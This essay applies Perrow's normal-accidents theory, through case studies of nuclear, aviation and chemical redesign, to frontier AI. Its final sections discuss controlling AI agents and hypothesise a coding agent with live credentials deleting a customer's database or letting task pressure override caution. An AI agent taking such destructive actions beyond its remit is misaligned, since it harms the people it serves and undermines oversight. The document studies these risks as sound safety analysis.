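# Decoupling and simplification as an alternative to abandoning dangerous AI systems

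## Perrow's theory and his advice short of abandonment

Decoupling and simplification are two ways to make a hazardous system safer without abandoning it. Decoupling removes links between the system's parts, or adds spare time and resources to them, so that failures do not spread. Simplification reduces the number of unplanned ways the parts can interact, or makes the interactions visible. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents that nobody can foresee or stop, and he offered both measures as an alternative to abandoning the most dangerous of them. It is an open question whether the same alternative exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. If so, Perrow's theory is a reason to rebuild these systems. Otherwise, it is a reason to stop running them or cut them back sharply,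 provided the worst they can do is grave enough.

Perrow was an organizational theorist whose work on accidents began with the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 he wrote a paper for the President's Commission on that accident. He published the argument in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and then extended it to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams, space missions and genetic engineering in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued with additions in 1999).

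### Three Mile Island

A pressurized-water reactor has two cooling loops. The primary loop carries heat away from the radioactive core, and the secondary loop uses that heat to make steam for the turbines. On March 28, 1979, the pumps of the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but they pumped against valves that workers had left closed after maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have shown this. Heat and pressure rose in the primary loop. A relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Dick Piccard (2011) writes in a teaching review of *Normal Accidents* that all four failures fell within the first thirteen seconds.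 The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

Other pumps were meanwhile forcing cold water into the core, but the operators cut them back because their instruments showed that the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs shocks in the pipes, was about to fill up, which they had been trained to prevent. No gauge showed the water level in the core. More than half of the core melted. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) credits a newcomer to the control room, about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four if it had occurred by itself.

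The President's Commission named the operators' actions as the major cause of the accident. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the human errors on poor equipment design, poor presentation of information, and faulty procedures and training. Perrow agreed with the consultants, but he also thought that even with better design and training, an accident would have happened at another plant at another time.

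Perrow's own article contains the best evidence against calling this accident unforeseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. The reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and suffered no damage. An engineer at another utility had described the dangerous sequence in a memo, which reached the manufacturer eleven months before the accident. Perrow replied that warnings stand out only in retrospect. He noted that utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and argued that a warning about one type of accident helps only operators who know they are in it. This is a good defence of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own engineers spent months trying to get a warning sent out. Their efforts suggest that the line between foreseeable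 and unforeseeable accidents is less sharp than Perrow's definitions make it.

### System accidents and component failure accidents

Those definitions depend on how failures are linked. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence, so better parts, maintenance or management could have prevented it. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", often small ones, which may lie in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Perrow also called system accidents "normal accidents", meaning that they are built into the system, not that they are frequent. He gave death as an example of something that is normal but happens to each of us only once.

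System accidents are a small minority of accidents. American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and by Piccard's account Perrow classed about a tenth of these events as accidents and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those as system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. Most famous disasters were not system accidents either. Perrow excluded the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers or workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) also excluded Fukushima, because the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He wrote that complexity and coupling aided such accidents but did not cause them. A redesign that prevented every system accident would therefore still allow the most common kind of disaster, unless it also stopped ordinary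 failures from spreading.

### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Its opposite is linearity. Neither has much to do with size or sophistication. Building F-16 fighter planes is anything but simple, Perrow observed, yet it is linear, while a university is complex. The difference is also one of degree, because linear interactions predominate everywhere. Piccard puts it at perhaps 90 percent linear interactions in the systems most prone to system accidents, against 99 percent in others. The encyclopedia article sets out the contrast in paired features:

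| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls that interact | Single-purpose controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

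Parts of a system that no designer connected can interact merely because they are close together, as the cargo and engines did on the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker on the Mississippi. The ship scraped a submerged wreck, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing of a shaft into the engine room, and exploded.

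A common-mode connection is one on which several parts depend. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another, but if the heat exchanger between them fails, both processes are disrupted and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. A common-mode failure occurs when several parts or safeguards fail at once because they share a cause. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that feedback loops can amplify a change, damp it or even reverse it, so nobody can be sure what a corrective step will do, and that controls that keep the readings steady can hide the original fault. At Three Mile Island, operators had only indirect information about the water in the core because no gauge measured it. A designer can put most of the right-hand column into practice by moving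 parts away from each other, giving each its own supply and installing the missing gauge.

Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. A tightly coupled system has no slack, meaning people have no spare time, resources or alternative routes to stop or repair a failure before it spreads. For example, the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other designs.

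| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps follow a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack in resources |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
| Substitutes limited and planned in advance | Substitutes found on the spot |

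The last two rows concern recovery. Operators of a tightly coupled plant depend on safety devices planned in advance, while people in a loosely coupled system can improvise. Even Three Mile Island allowed a little improvisation. The staff circulated coolant with two pumps that were not built for cooling the core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days.

Loose coupling has drawbacks too. Designers who count on lucky escapes tend to leave out even obvious safety devices. Perrow also noted in 1981 that loose coupling "muffles warnings". The plants, the manufacturer and the regulator were only loosely tied to one another, which is partly why the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. But he doubted that tighter ties would have helped, since every plant would have received too many signals from all the others.

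### The chart and catastrophic potential

Perrow charted some two dozen kinds of system by complexity and coupling. He put nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning and work with recombinant DNA in the dangerous quadrant, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand what has gone wrong but may be unable to stop the failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled.

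He placed them by judgement, without measurements. SINTEF reports the objection that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test empirically. Perrow could point to one study, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, that made both concepts measurable for petrochemical plants and supported the theory. Systems can also move on the chart, so a system's place in normal operation may be a poor guide to its place in an emergency. The crew of Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, lost control of a well during an operation that its planners had not considered particularly complex. They then needed more drilling mud to seal the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas rising through the sea. They also needed the main power supply, which was off for fear of igniting the gas.

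Perrow judged how much harm a system can do separately from the two axes. He called this its catastrophic potential, and looked at who the victims would be as well as how many. He left operators out of the count, and treated more than a hundred deaths among passengers and other users as a catastrophe. He gave the most weight to bystanders and future generations, because they get little or nothing in return for the risk. He therefore ranked nuclear power, nuclear weapons and DNA accidents highest. Chemical plants came some way behind, since he expected their accidents to kill bystanders "in the hundreds, normally". The chemical plant accident at Bhopal happened in the year the book came out and killed, by his later figures, between 4,000 and 10,000 people.

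Perrow also concluded from Bhopal that a catastrophe requires several conditions to coincide. There must be a large release, wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby without warning, and a weak emergency response. The US government counted 17 releases with Bhopal's potential at American plants in twenty years, but the other conditions never coincided. Distance and warning can therefore reduce the harm from an accident even if the plant remains just as complex and tightly coupled.

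### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

The 1984 book uses another chart for policy, which plots net catastrophic potential against the cost of alternatives. Net catastrophic potential covers component failure accidents as well as system accidents. The cost of alternatives is what society would have to spend or give up to get the same benefits another way. Perrow drew curves across this chart to separate three classes of system. He would abandon systems with high catastrophic potential and low-cost alternatives, such as nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict systems that are somewhat less risky or harder to replace, including some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, among them chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

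Perrow placed chemical plants in the same dangerous quadrant as nuclear plants, but still put them in the mildest class. Complexity and tight coupling were therefore not enough for him to reject a technology. His case against nuclear power also depended on the premise that the country could do without it at little economic cost. In 1981 he supported this with the claim that reactors supplied about twelve percent of American electricity, while more than twice that capacity stood idle in other power stations outside peak hours. He admitted that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic dislocation, but thought this might be better than the contamination of a populated area. A review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) called his treatment of the economic consequences "vague and superficial", and Perrow himself described his balancing as impressionistic. The criticism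 is fair, and much of his argument depends on this premise. Anyone who extends the scheme to a new technology has to estimate the economic cost of doing without it, and Perrow left no method for that.

### Redesign

By 2001 Perrow was putting the options a little differently, saying that systems with extensive catastrophic potential should be "abandoned, scaled back sharply to reduce the potential, or completely redesigned" so that their interactions become more linear and their coupling looser. Scaling back a plant leaves it with less to release, even if it fails as often as before. Redesigning it gives failures fewer chances to combine and spread, though the plant may still hold just as much dangerous material.

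The same article suggests that operators downsize, even if that makes them less efficient, or move away from cities, and that governments make the owners of risky systems pay for their accidents. Perrow's example of decoupling concerns the pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear power plants. A power failure or a malfunction in the plant can set them off, and the engineering doesn't require them to be there. He also thought history supported redesign, since many systems began in the dangerous quadrant and almost all of them, including air traffic control, were made more linear or more loosely coupled. He even allowed that people might eventually find ways to do the same for nuclear power, which seems at odds with his call to abandon it.

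Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling were hard to remove because they usually make systems more efficient. Shared heat saves fuel, for example, and tight schedules raise output. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) therefore presented his structural remedies as difficult and acknowledged their drawbacks. Designers can divide a system into units connected by monitored links, although this is inefficient. They can choose robust, inelegant designs over elegant, sensitive ones, although this goes against engineers' taste. He also advised building in redundancy and other safety measures from the start, because those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. A monitored link reduces both complexity and coupling if it replaces several unmonitored ones, because failures then have fewer paths to spread along and someone is watching the paths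 that remain.

The rest of the 1999 advice concerns people. Organizations should give some members the explicit job of doubting, work out worst cases, and reward those who report errors. Perrow thought it most important to give outsiders a larger role in investigating accidents and changing the organization, so that a dense network of independent bodies oversees the risky system. He expected secretive organizations to be the least likely to make such changes. So although his theory is about structure, he did not think engineers could carry out a redesign alone.

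In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow called the technical side of this modularity. An integrated system is built for fast and efficient operation, but a failure can spread from part to part. A network of modules can be just as complex overall, but its designers assume that some parts will fail and arrange the boundaries so that a failure in one module does not cascade into the next. They can also test each module separately. Modularity makes complexity "less interactive" and coupling "less tight". Modularity can also be lost. American law had kept commercial and investment banking apart since the 1930s, which gave finance a degree of modularity, until a rule change in 1999 let one firm do both. Perrow counted the concentration that followed among the things that magnified the risks before the 2008 crisis.

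### The condition for abandonment

In his 2012 essay, Perrow also argued that existing nuclear power plants should be abandoned because they had catastrophic potential and "could not be modularized or decentralized". Decentralizing here means spreading out hazardous materials, people and control so that no single failure can reach them all. Perrow was writing about one technology, so reading this as a general rule goes slightly beyond the text. SINTEF's summary of his theory also generalizes, listing the strategies in order. The first two are to reduce the complexity and loosen the coupling. If neither is possible, the next is to fit the organization to what remains, with local control for complexity and central control for tight coupling, though Perrow thought no organization could fully achieve both. The last is to discard the system, if it has catastrophic potential and nobody can apply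 any of the other strategies.

Unlike the 1984 rule, this one leaves out the cost of alternatives and depends only on a system's catastrophic potential and whether it can be redesigned. The 1984 rule could lead a society to abandon a system that engineers might have improved, because alternatives were cheap, or to keep one that they could not improve, because alternatives were expensive. The later rule is the better test of whether redesign can replace abandonment, but it cannot settle whether a society should keep a technology, since a system that people could rebuild safely may still not be worth the expense.

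The words "could not" also matter. In Piccard's account, the obstacle in the nuclear case is physical, because fission products keep giving off heat for days after a shutdown, on much the same timetable in every power reactor, and no rearrangement of pumps and valves changes that. A system that its owners keep integrated only because it is cheaper or faster is different. It passes Perrow's test, but only in theory until somebody rebuilds it, and he complained in 2012 that most industries were moving the other way. Some critics also think he gave up on redesign too early. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper by safety engineers, calls the theory unnecessarily pessimistic about the chances of dealing with such systems effectively.

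Frontier AI meets the condition for abandonment only if its worst possible harm is catastrophic and no workable change to the models, their tools and permissions, or the organizations that run them would keep a failure close to where it began. Possible changes include isolated computing environments, limits on speed, required human approval at certain steps, modular systems, models that answer questions without taking actions, and slower development. Some of these add slack and others remove links, but some may do neither.

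## How other industries loosened coupling, and where they could not

Perrow's best example of a successful redesign is air traffic control, whose improvement he credited in *Normal Accidents* to better organization and "technological fixes". Chemical companies have made similar changes at some plants. American nuclear power instead became more tightly coupled, although newer reactor designs have partly reopened the question of whether that coupling can be loosened.

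### Air traffic control

Before the Second World War, American controllers tracked each instrument flight on a strip of paper and kept aircraft at least ten minutes or ten miles apart, according to political scientist Todd La Porte's *The United States Air Traffic System* (1988). In clear weather, pilots could instead fly under visual rules and look out for each other. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Historical Chronology* (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. It attributes them partly to controllers' inability to separate visual traffic from instrument traffic, or slow aircraft from fast ones.

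On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying under visual rules in uncongested airspace, and La Porte writes that they had left their normal routes to show passengers the view. The two flights had no planned connection and interacted only because they came close together, like the oil tank and the engine room on Perrow's tanker. The accident was a major reason Congress created a new federal aviation agency in 1958, which rebuilt the system over the next two decades.

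The first step was to reserve airspace. After 1956, aircraft flying in cloud above 24,000 feet had to follow a controller's directions. After three more accidents in 1958, the government extended this requirement to the main airways between 17,000 and 35,000 feet, whatever the weather. By 1980, every aircraft above 18,000 feet had to be logged in, visible on radar and in radio contact with a control center. Separate tiers of airways also kept jets away from slower propeller planes. These rules reduced complexity because different kinds of traffic had fewer chances to meet unexpectedly.

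Controllers also divide the sky into sectors, and each flight into phases such as takeoff, cruise and arrival. In a handoff between sectors, the receiving controller accepts the aircraft before it crosses the boundary. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe these boundaries as limited and controlled interfaces between sectors that otherwise do not interact. A controller who falls behind can therefore disrupt a neighboring sector only through the aircraft at the boundary, and that sector's controller can make those aircraft wait.

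Within a sector, the distance between aircraft provides the slack. By the 1980s controllers had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, with three miles allowed near airports. A jet covers six or seven miles a minute, so five miles is only about 45 seconds of flight, but that is usually enough for a controller to notice a mistake and radio a correction. The distances have a mathematical basis. *Thirty Years of Modeling Midair Collisions* describes how operations researchers have estimated collision risks since the 1960s, beginning with aircraft on parallel courses over the North Atlantic. The FAA also enforced the minimum strictly; La Porte reports that it dismissed controllers who had three moderate losses of separation in a career.

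Finally, the FAA began to limit how much traffic entered the system. In the 1960s, after congestion around New York seriously delayed almost 2,000 aircraft in one day, it restricted the use of certain airports for the first time. From 1970, a central office calculated each day how much traffic the national system could handle. An aircraft can wait safely on the ground, much as a stock exchange can halt trading after a sharp fall. Controllers can also clear the airspace in an emergency, as they did on September 11, 2001, when they grounded 4,000 flights in two hours, according to *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (Columbia News, 2022).

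Safety improved greatly over the same period. By La Porte's figures, domestic airlines had 4.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1940 and 0.22 in 1980, although they flew nearly nine times as many hours. Decoupling cannot account for all of this improvement, because the figures also include accidents with other causes, such as engine failures. Private flying also became almost twelve times safer, although controllers directed much less of it. Safety kept improving after the new structure was in place. Fortune (2025) reports a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra which found that, by one measure, air travel becomes about twice as safe nearly every decade. Yet Dulac and colleagues say that air traffic control itself had hardly changed in thirty years, so much of the later gain must have had other causes.

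The record of collisions is a better test. A collision over New York in 1960 killed 134 people while the overhaul was still under way. Another over Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 82 after a private pilot entered controlled airspace without clearance. From then until 2025, no commercial plane with ten or more people aboard had a fatal midair collision in the United States, according to the Iowa Department of Transportation. Both decoupling and an added safeguard contributed to this record. The FAA introduced cockpit warning systems in response to Cerritos and an earlier collision over San Diego, and it credits them with preventing many collisions.

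Since loose coupling can keep warnings from getting through, aviation also had to find a way to pass on lessons between organizations. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and misinterpreted reports from controllers. United Airlines' reporting program had already warned its own pilots about the hazard, but TWA had no such program. The following year the government set up a national reporting system, supervised by NASA, that gave pilots and controllers immunity in all but extreme cases. It soon received over 4,000 reports a year. A system like this lets organizations share information without creating a new way for failures to spread between them.

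### The Potomac collision

The 38-year run ended on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes airspace where helicopters and airliners were not decoupled. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path with no procedure for keeping the two kinds of traffic apart. Controllers had come to rely on pilots to see and avoid each other because this kept traffic moving. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners.

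That night one controller was handling both the helicopters and the airport's local traffic. He told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of them pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds just then and blocked that part of the message. The helicopter was also above the maximum altitude for its route. These small failures combined much as they do in a system accident, but by Perrow's standard the accident was probably avoidable, because controllers had repeatedly warned of the danger and several sources of data showed it.

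Most of the remedies added more decoupling. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route from its charts, and the NTSB recommended that all helicopter routes be vertically separated from approach and departure paths. The NTSB also asked the FAA to reconsider how many arrivals the airport could handle. La Porte had described the underlying pressure in 1988, writing that managers try to "pack the system" by keeping aircraft barely farther apart than the legal minimum. Managers are tempted to use up slack that looks idle, so people have to keep protecting it long after the redesign.

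### Inherently safer chemical plants

Chemical engineers developed their own version of Perrow's advice after an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough, England, in 1974. Only a small part of the plant's cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the operators had to keep a large quantity circulating. When a temporary pipe failed, much of it escaped and exploded. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that before engineers designed devices to contain a dangerous material, they should ask whether they needed so much of it. His approach, which he summed up as "what you don't have, can't leak", became known as inherently safer design.

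Kletz recommended keeping smaller inventories, substituting less hazardous materials, using milder temperatures and pressures, and building simpler plants. Smaller inventories and safer materials mainly reduce catastrophic potential. Milder conditions often give operators more time to respond, which loosens coupling, and simpler plants have fewer unplanned interactions. Companies planned for failure in this way before the approach had a name. Perrow writes that in the nineteenth century DuPont built the river-facing walls of its Delaware powder works from flimsy material so that the frequent explosions would blow out over the water and spare the neighboring sheds.

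The best-known case for smaller inventories is Bhopal. The plant there made a pesticide from methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that it produced in one step and used up in another. The company didn't sell the liquid, but stored it in large tanks between the two steps. In December 1984 water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes, and the reaction drove the contents out as gas over the city. Afterwards some manufacturers rearranged their processes to use the chemical almost as soon as they made it, which left very little to escape. Manufacturers can also make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate.

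Removing the tank tightens coupling, in Perrow's terms. A stored supply is a form of slack because it lets the second step continue while the first is down for repair. Without it, a fault in one step quickly stops the other. Removing the tank is still clearly worthwhile, since a stopped plant does far less harm than a cloud of poison. Designers therefore cannot always loosen coupling and reduce catastrophic potential at the same time.

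Inherently safer design works where companies adopt it, but not all of the industry did. Soon after Bhopal, a toxic release at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia sent about 100 people to hospital. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the release, and afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen. Its owners went on storing methyl isocyanate there for more than twenty years. In the same article, Perrow wrote that accidents in petrochemical plants were rising, apparently because companies were giving the riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained contractors.

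### Nuclear power

Perrow's explanation of the nuclear case is also about efficiency. He contrasted American reactors with Canada's CANDU design, which he said was reportedly more forgiving and safer but far less efficient. The Americans had adopted what he called the "race horse" models of the nuclear navy. A ship's reactor was small and did not have to produce a huge output continuously for long periods. Power companies enlarged the same basic design to a size that Perrow considered unsafe, because they wanted to make electricity more cheaply. He gave no accident rates for the two designs, so his comparison is better evidence that designers had a choice than that Canada's choice was safer.

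Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize Perrow on similar grounds in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They think he generalized from the United States, where one basic reactor design had dominated for political reasons, to nuclear power everywhere. Although engineers can't change the physics of fission, they can choose how complex and tightly coupled a plant is. For example, the steam generators chosen for Three Mile Island could boil dry several times faster than some others.

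Newer, passively safe reactors go further. They remove the heat they still produce after a shutdown by gravity, natural circulation and evaporation, without pumps that need outside power. Westinghouse's AP1000, which now runs in China and the United States, is designed to cool itself for 72 hours without action by the operators. China also runs a plant with two small reactors whose fuel is sealed in graphite balls. In tests in 2023, its operators cut off the normal cooling and the reactors cooled down by themselves.

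Because of these designs, Perrow's claim that nobody can redesign nuclear power no longer holds for every possible reactor, though it still has force for the existing fleet. Giving operators three days instead of three minutes to find a fault makes the system much more loosely coupled. However, the larger reactors hold as much radioactive material as before, and most of the world's nuclear plants are older designs that their owners cannot easily convert. Efficiency also remains an obstacle, since each of the two small Chinese reactors produces only about a tenth as much electricity as an AP1000, and the American AP1000s opened years late and far over budget.

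### Were the reliable organizations ever in the dangerous quadrant?

Some researchers thought that good organization could make a dangerous system safe without a redesign. La Porte and his Berkeley colleagues Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers, which had avoided catastrophe for long periods despite their hazards. They called these high-reliability organizations. As Leveson and colleagues summarize the theory, such organizations give safety a high priority, have deep technical expertise, and notice and learn from small problems. They also let front-line workers depart from the rules in a crisis.

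Aircraft carriers were the most striking case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) accepted that Perrow's pessimism about tightly coupled, hazardous work seemed well founded in general. But a carrier's crew is young and mostly inexperienced, and half its officers leave each year. Rochlin and colleagues noted that the ship has to rebuild its working organization from scratch about every eighteen months, and still performs very well. If carriers are complex and tightly coupled, their record suggests that people can run such a system safely as it is.

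Dulac and colleagues reject that premise. They argue that air traffic control is safe because designers deliberately decoupled it. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when commanders could delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flights in bad weather, with little consequence. Both systems were also well understood. La Porte and another colleague, Paula Consolini, had themselves written that such organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading, the organizations were not in the dangerous quadrant when the researchers studied them, so their success supports Perrow.

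The argument is stronger for air traffic control than for carriers. La Porte had already described air traffic control as less tightly coupled to the systems around it than railways, power grids or telephone networks were. Dulac and colleagues say that war makes carriers less safe, but they found no statistics comparing accident rates in war and peace. One of their two examples, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier. They also point out that landing accidents on carriers are fairly common even in peacetime, which makes carriers a doubtful model of reliability.

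This reasoning could become circular, because a defender of Perrow could call any safe system loosely coupled. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. The objection does not apply to air traffic control, because anyone can verify the sectors and separation distances without looking at the accident record. The Berkeley researchers were still right that organization matters, since controllers must maintain the five miles of separation, and the managers around Reagan National let their margin disappear. But the researchers' cases do not show that a well-run organization can keep a tightly coupled and poorly understood system safe.

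### Conditions for success

The successful redesigns dealt with parts that make errors but do not try to get around barriers. Engineers can estimate how often aircraft will drift off course or crews will misunderstand instructions, and how large those errors will be. At Cerritos, one pilot crossing a boundary without permission was enough to defeat the system. The September 11 hijackers deliberately steered their aircraft at buildings. Separation distances gave no protection against them, so controllers had to order every other flight to land.

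The people in charge also understood the process well enough to know where they could separate its parts. Air traffic controllers know what an aircraft can do in the next minute, and chemists knew which reactions would let them avoid storing methyl isocyanate. NASA understood the Space Shuttle less well. Dulac and colleagues report that foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades without anyone fully understanding why. At any time, NASA was flying the Shuttle with waivers for unresolved problems on more than 3,000 of the just over 4,000 components whose failure could contribute to its loss.

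Somebody also had to accept the efficiency lost by loosening coupling. Dulac and colleagues think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but Leveson and colleagues warn that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. In aviation, La Porte found that airlines, private pilots and budget officials resisted the cost of safety measures, while airline pilots, controllers and passengers pressed for them. The passengers included members of Congress, who often flew between Washington and their home states. After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a plane crash in 1935, Congress sped up the modernization of air navigation. People who live beside a chemical plant seldom have that kind of influence over its design.

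## Where frontier AI sits on Perrow's chart

Frontier AI has less clear boundaries than air traffic control or chemical plants, because the term can mean a trained model, a program that uses the model to act on other computers, a group of such programs, or the company that trains, tests and releases them. These four belong in different places on Perrow's chart.

The system's boundary also determines what counts as an accident. Perrow defined an accident as substantial damage to "a defined system", as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET*. He used "incident" for failures at the level of a part or unit. If a coding program deletes a customer's database, the customer has had an accident, but the company that trained the model may not have had even an incident. Most earlier writers placed AI on the chart as a whole, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*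 (2026) says that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment needs an account of how its parts interact.

### Earlier placements

Perrow left AI and other software off his chart. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI met all of Perrow's criteria. He called AI systems complex because nobody can prove how a neural network will behave or test it in every situation it may meet, and many of them tightly coupled because they act so quickly that people may be unable to stop an error in time. He added that developers with a deadline may find it inconvenient to report small anomalies, and that competition, above all in war and cyberspace, rewards speed. These pressures help explain why the owners of AI systems might leave the coupling tight.

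Maas allowed for exceptions, since the setting mattered to him as much as the software. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences, for example, takes effect only as fast as the courts act on its advice, which leaves time to notice mistakes.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy put current AI in the complex but loosely coupled cell, with universities, because few systems at the time connected one model to another. They put future AI in the complex and tightly coupled cell, with nuclear plants, because they expected companies to link language models to cars, payment systems and other software. Reason's magazine article *Artificial Intelligence* doesn't distinguish between current and future AI, and puts AI next to nuclear plants and space missions.

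Bianchi and colleagues cited the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early language model, as one sign of its complexity. This is weak evidence, since Perrow did not mean size by complexity. Better evidence is their point that engineers cannot directly interpret how such a model will respond to an input it has not seen. They also proposed adding availability and incompleteness to Perrow's framework. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain a model and a failure can begin anywhere. Incompleteness means that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. For incompleteness, they drew on a workshop paper by Chan (2021), *Loss of control*, which warned of undesired consequences when real data differ from the data a model learned from. Neither addition changes a system's place on Perrow's two axes, because availability affects how many accidents to expect and incompleteness affects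 how often a component fails.

Agents now belong in the tightly coupled cell where Bianchi and colleagues placed future AI systems. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes actions as well as giving answers. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a commentary on their paper, dates the change to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which connected its models to other services. Mollick (2026) writes in *Agency and Agents* that for much of the last few years an AI would wait in a chat window until somebody asked it for something, and that this is no longer always true. Bianchi and colleagues had written that AI systems could not start on tasks they weren't designed for. Agents now do so routinely, although many people still use the same models only to answer questions.

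### The model alone

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers used to build translation software as a chain of separate steps, each with checks that could catch an error before it spread. Now a single neural network does the whole job, which looks like a simplification on a diagram because one box has replaced several.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that replacing many components with one large model makes a system more complex by Perrow's criteria. The design, they write, has only collapsed "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion" into a single component. The steps of translation still affect one another inside the network, but engineers can no longer put checks between them. People also have less direct information about the process and understand it less well. The argument is conceptual, and they do not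 measure how many interactions a model contains. Researchers who study the inside of models have begun to make some of these interactions visible, so the information may improve.

The coupling is loose as long as a person decides whether to act on the model's answer. The user can ask again, try another model or ignore the answer. A model used this way belongs with universities on Perrow's chart, where Bianchi and colleagues put it.

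### One agent with tools

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its program files, the internet, and credentials that let it change the company's live service. The agent's model proposes an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The table shows this agent's scores on Perrow's eight features of complexity, then on his six features of tight coupling. The scores are judgements, as Perrow's own placements were.

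| Perrow's feature | Does the agent have it? | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Yes: one process can reach test files, live data and web pages | Design |
| Common-mode connections | Yes: one model writes and checks the code, and one credential may open several systems | Design |
| Interconnected subsystems | Yes: changes to the code flow into the live service | Design |
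| Few possible substitutions | No: a programmer or another model can take over | Design |
| Many feedback loops | Yes: each result shapes the next action | Nature of an agent |
| Controls that interact | Yes: an instruction to finish the task can weaken an instruction to be careful | Nature of the model |
| Indirect information | Yes: people see logs and the model's own account of its reasoning | Both |
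| Limited understanding | Yes: nobody can fully explain why the model chose an action | Nature of the model |
| The process cannot wait | No: the agent can stop between any two actions | Nature of the work |
| Steps follow a fixed order | No: the agent chooses the order | Nature of the model |
| Only one method | No: the agent can try many | Nature of the model |
| Little slack | Yes: it acts faster than the staff can review | Design |
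| Only planned buffers and backups | Yes: deleted data are lost unless somebody kept a copy | Design |
| Only planned substitutes | Partly: staff can improvise repairs if they still know the code | Design |

The agent has seven of the eight features of complexity but only two or three of the six features of tight coupling. This count understates the coupling, because an agent with live credentials can alter a running service in seconds. If the company also keeps no backups, the agent belongs in the dangerous quadrant. An agent that works on a copy of the code without credentials is about as loosely coupled as the model alone.

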